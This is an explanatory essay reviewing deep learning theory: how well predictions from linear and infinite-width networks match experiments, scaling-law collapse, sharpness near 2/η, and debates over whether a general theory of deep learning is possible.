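Even a prediction fixed in advance can be hard to confirm. The networks in *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks* (2026) learn modular addition, which is addition on a clock with p hours. According to the theory, accuracy curves for different p should coincide once time is rescaled by a power of p, and an analysis of the neurons gives an exponent of 1.444. Over 350 runs, the best fit was 1.50 for the average accuracy curves and 1.39 for the half-way times. The prediction lies between these values, but a guess of 1.5 has the same average error, 0.055. The experiment therefore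 supports an exponent in this range but doesn't favour the theory over the guess.

### Predictions from linear networks

The linear prediction that has done best in checks of this kind is the length of the first plateau, for which Rawal and DeWeese, as described earlier, fixed their predictions in advance and tested simpler alternatives. Other predictions transfer only in outline. Park, Bocchi and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics*, solve a linear model with a single weight matrix W, which learns to imitate a target matrix W\*. With unlimited Gaussian data and step size ε, each step of gradient descent replaces W with

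(1 − ε)W + εW\*

A training step of size ε below 1 shrinks the random starting weights and adds some of the target. If W is square and W\* has rank one, the target's direction stands out from the randomness after one step when ε exceeds σ/(1 + σ), where σ is the scale of the starting weights. This threshold is 0.5 for σ = 1 and 0.09 for σ = 0.1. If ε is below the threshold, the direction takes more steps to emerge. Training diverges when ε exceeds 2.

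Park and colleagues plot these thresholds on a map of step size against starting scale, then train nonlinear and multilayer networks, some on real data. They report that the boundaries keep the qualitative structure of the linear model's map. The map is therefore useful for knowing what kinds of behaviour to expect, but an engineer could not use the linear formula to calculate a learning rate for these networks.

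*How are linear representations learned?* (July 2026) makes more detailed predictions. Interpretability researchers often assume that a network represents a concept as a direction in its hidden activation space. Suppose the data are pictures of red and blue squares and circles. Subtracting the average activations for red circles from those for red squares gives one direction for shape, and doing the same with blue objects gives another. The paper defines their alignment as the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they are parallel and 0 if they are perpendicular. When alignment is high, a detector trained on red objects to recognise squares tends to work on blue ones too.

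The solvable model is a linear network with one hidden layer. It assumes that the output weights are always at their best values for the current hidden layer, and that the data satisfy certain symmetries. The hidden activations then split into independent components. Two of them matter here: one for shape, and one for the interaction between shape and colour, which makes the two shape directions differ. If a component has strength a in the inputs and b in the targets, its strength λ in the hidden layer obeys

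dλ/dt = 2γabλ / (1 + γλ)²

where a larger γ means a weaker penalty on the output weights. While λ is small, it grows exponentially at a rate proportional to ab. If shape has the larger ab, it soon leaves the interaction far behind, and alignment approaches 1. Once λ is large, it grows only in proportion to √(abt), so the interaction partly catches up.

Let ν be the strength of the interaction divided by the strength of shape. The alignment is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν), and training brings the hidden layer's ν to the geometric mean of the inputs' ν and the targets' ν. For example, if ν is 0.25 in the inputs and 0.04 in the targets, their alignments are 0.60 and 0.92, and the hidden layer's alignment ends at 0.82. With three hidden layers that stay balanced, the last layer's alignment ends at 0.88, because depth moves the result closer to the targets.

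Smaller starting weights bring the peak alignment closer to 1 and make it last longer. An experiment that stops at a fixed time could therefore show nearly perfect alignment in a network that would eventually settle at 0.82, so the prediction has to include when to measure.

The paper extends the theory to infinitely wide networks with one nonlinear hidden layer. The final alignment can be close to the linear value with erf, an S-shaped activation similar to tanh, but completely different with ReLU. If the targets contain no interaction, a linear network always ends with an alignment of 1. Under some further symmetry assumptions, a ReLU network does so only if the interaction in the inputs is no stronger than shape. When the interaction is about 3.5 times as strong as shape, the formula gives a final alignment of zero. The alignment approaches −1, where the two shape directions are opposite,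 as the interaction gets stronger still.

At every moment of training with erf or leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero), alignment is never stronger after the activation function than before it.

The tests go well beyond these settings:

- In small ResNets trained on images of coloured shapes, with 20 random seeds, peak alignment fell as the starting weights grew. Final alignment rose with depth, and also from layer to layer within a network.
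- In DINOv3, a vision model, removing the activation function just before the point of measurement raised or preserved the alignment for shape in every layer.
- In Gemma 4, a language model, the same change raised alignment for all 18 bilingual concepts tested, each built from 80 word pairs. Detectors generalised at least as well for 17 of them, with an average gain of about one percentage point.
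- In recordings from macaques, two concepts were more aligned in a later visual area than in an earlier one.

The ResNet results support the predicted directions of change, but not the predicted values. The macaque result is weaker evidence, because anyone who expects later brain areas to represent more general properties would have predicted it too. Removing the activation function is the most distinctive test, since one might expect disabling part of a trained model to make its representations worse. Both models use GELU activations, which the theorem doesn't cover, so the result also suggests that the effect occurs beyond the cases covered by the proof. But the paper acknowledges that the theory doesn't extend to deep nonlinear networks, so the predictions that the ResNet results confirm come from the linear model.

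### Jumps in rank and jumps in scale

Menon's comparison between jumps in rank and jumps in scale rests on much less formal evidence. When a deep linear network fills in a matrix, its effective rank stays level for a long time and then suddenly drops by about one. For ordinary networks, he describes his classroom projects in a few sentences, gives no measurements, and calls the results "numerical experiments, not theorems".

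It isn't clear how the two networks correspond, since the linear network's rank falls while the ordinary network's fit gains finer oscillations. Learning coarse features before fine ones is also weak evidence for the comparison, because networks in the lazy regime do this too, as their kernels usually favour slowly varying functions. In that regime, however, each component of the error shrinks exponentially from the start, with no plateau. A better test would be to start with smaller weights and measure whether the plateaus between jumps lengthen as the linear theory predicts.

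### Finite networks as approximations to infinite ones

Predictions from infinitely wide networks depend on a different idea, which Simon and colleagues call the discretization hypothesis. It holds that a finite network approximates an infinite one, much as a grid of points approximates continuous space when a computer solves a differential equation. Width and depth correspond to the number of grid points, and a finer grid gives a smaller error. If so, finite size typically makes a network perform worse, and its advantage is that it saves data, time, memory and computation. The hypothesis, which nobody has yet made precise, would be false if finite size had a general benefit that couldn't be obtained in any other way.

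Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, tested how wide a network must be before further width makes little difference. They used maximal-update scaling and obtained these approximate widths:

| Task | Passes through the data | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M (small images) | 1 | 128 |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 4 | 512 |
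| Wikitext-103 (text) | 1 | 4,000 |

Engineers use networks of these widths, and GPT-3 had a width of 12,288. Besides having similar average losses, wide networks gave similar scores to individual test examples, and their hidden representations and attention patterns became more alike as width grew. The networks were learning features, so this agreement isn't just a property of the lazy regime.

The agreement fails on ImageNet and text, where narrow networks follow the wide ones early in training and then fall behind, so the width needed for agreement grows with training time. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks removes the effects of their random starting weights, but the average still performs worse than one wide network. Vyas and colleagues trace part of this gap to the kernels of narrow networks, where more of the task lies in components that train slowly. Late in training,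 the rate at which the loss approaches its wide-network value as width grows depends on the task, whereas the standard theory of small corrections to the infinite limit predicts that doubling the width always halves the gap.

Repeating the training data causes further problems. When networks were trained many times on the same 200,000 images, their test losses converged but their training losses did not, even at the largest widths. When half the labels were wrong, some groups of narrow networks outperformed groups of wider ones, contrary to the usual rule that wider is better.

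Vyas and colleagues used their widest network as a stand-in for the infinite one, so they tested consistency between widths rather than agreement with a calculated limit. *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compared finite networks directly with the limit in the lazy regime, where the limit is a fixed, computable kernel. The inputs had five coordinates, and the target was a simple quadratic function of four of them. Networks of width 64 to 512 came closer to the kernel's predictions as they got wider, and after a brief initial period the gap shrank during training. The test clearly succeeded, but the target was easy and the limit involves no feature learning.

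*Spectral Reach* (Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues, 2026) measures which components of a network's current kernel are reducing the loss, using a weighted average of the components' relative strengths. If a kernel has two components with 90% and 10% of its total strength, the measure is 0.9 when all the remaining error lies along the strong one and 0.1 when it lies along the weak one. In language and image models, the measure fell during training. It fell further in larger models, so these continued to learn from weaker components. Models with frozen features stalled, while feature-learning models compensated by increasing the size of their gradients. A fixed-kernel theory can explain why weak components are learned last, but not this compensation.

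Developers usually train larger models for longer, so a limit with a fixed training time may not be the right one. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) increased size and training time together. They trained transformers with about 10 million to 80 million parameters, subtracted the estimated lowest possible loss from each loss curve, and divided the result by its final value. The curves for all sizes nearly coincided. When the learning rate decreased to zero, the differences between sizes were smaller than those between random seeds for much of training.

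They explain the basic effect with a formula that fits many loss curves. For training time t and p parameters, and in suitable units, the loss above its floor is

t^(−μ) + p^(−ν)

where μ and ν are constants that depend on the task. The most efficient training time for each size keeps the two terms in a fixed ratio at the end of training, so size cancels out of the rescaled curve. If μ = ν = ½, for example, every model has 1.5 times its final excess loss a quarter of the way through training. This explanation takes the power laws as given and doesn't derive them from the equations of training.

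Checking whether the rescaled curves coincide can also reveal differences in training dynamics that don't show up in the final loss. When Qiu and colleagues kept the learning rate constant across widths instead of using maximal-update scaling, the rescaled curves separated, even at small sizes where the final losses were virtually identical.

When several quantities grow at once, the result may depend on how they grow. *Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) finds that for these networks the result is the same whether width or depth goes to infinity first. Simon and colleagues warn that other limits don't commute, and that the outcome can depend on a ratio such as training examples to parameters.

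The discretization hypothesis also has a possible counterexample. In *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025), networks that learn a sequence of tasks partly forget the earlier ones. Extra width reduces this forgetting in the lazy regime but increases it when feature learning is strong, so finite width is an advantage in the second case. This would refute the hypothesis only if the advantage were general and could not be obtained by other means, such as making training lazier.

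### What kind of theory to aim for

Theorists disagree about what would count as success. In his slides *Mathematical and sociological questions in LLM Theory, Deep Learning Theory*, Telgarsky puts necessary and sufficient conditions for feature learning first among his open problems. Such a theorem would specify exactly when features form. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behaviour to rigorous bounds on the worst case, and they expect experiments to reveal some laws before anyone can derive them.

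Simon and colleagues have in mind coarse laws that don't require a solution for every weight. One of their examples concerns sharpness, the greatest curvature of the loss at the current weights. Under gradient descent on the full data set with learning rate η, sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value. The value 2/η comes from a quadratic loss with curvature h, where each step multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηh, so the weights oscillate more and more widely if h exceeds 2/η. For η = 0.01, the limit is 200. Later work explains why training usually doesn't diverge at this limit, and its predictions for the path of the weights closely match experiments. No one has yet explained quantitatively why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

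Sceptics doubt that a general theory is possible or worth the effort, because able researchers have failed to find one in decades of trying. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that it has produced many new phenomena to measure, and that more people from more fields now work on the problem. They also note that major sciences usually took decades to develop. These are reasons to keep trying, but they aren't evidence that a general theory exists.

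Another objection is that theorists understand only toy systems far simpler than language models. This objection has the best-supported reply, which is that partial theories already help engineers to transfer hyperparameters from small models to large ones, plan training runs with scaling laws, trace a model's outputs to its training data and design optimisers. But the theory still lags behind practice. For example, infinite-width theory doesn't fully explain why hyperparameter transfer works at widths far smaller than the number of training examples. These successes show that theories of separate parts can be useful, but they don't show that those theories will combine into one.

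*thoughts on learning mechanics*, a LessWrong post about the paper, defends toy models by analogy with physics, where students first study the harmonic oscillator as a pendulum and then see it again in electromagnetism and quantum field theory. The analogy makes the strategy reasonable, but researchers still need to test deep linear networks before trusting them as much as the harmonic oscillator.

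Some critics say the field needs a theory of data. Simon and colleagues largely agree, but say it needs both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn that structure. They acknowledge that no framework can reliably predict scaling-law exponents from the data set and architecture in realistic settings. Activation functions make this gap more serious, because a nonlinear network responds to far more features of its data than a linear one does.

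A related objection is that equations for weights can't capture the high-level behaviour that matters, such as a model's goals and personality. One reply, also an analogy, is that physics, biology and psychology study living things at different levels, and AI will need to be studied at several levels too.

The last objection is that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues answer that theory is already useful, and that safety will require some human oversight of AI, which a theory people can follow would make easier. The first point rests on the evidence already discussed, and the second is an argument about what safety requires. Writing in April 2026, they also thought AI working alone was unlikely to suddenly solve deep learning theory and expected breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI, but they offered no evidence for this forecast.
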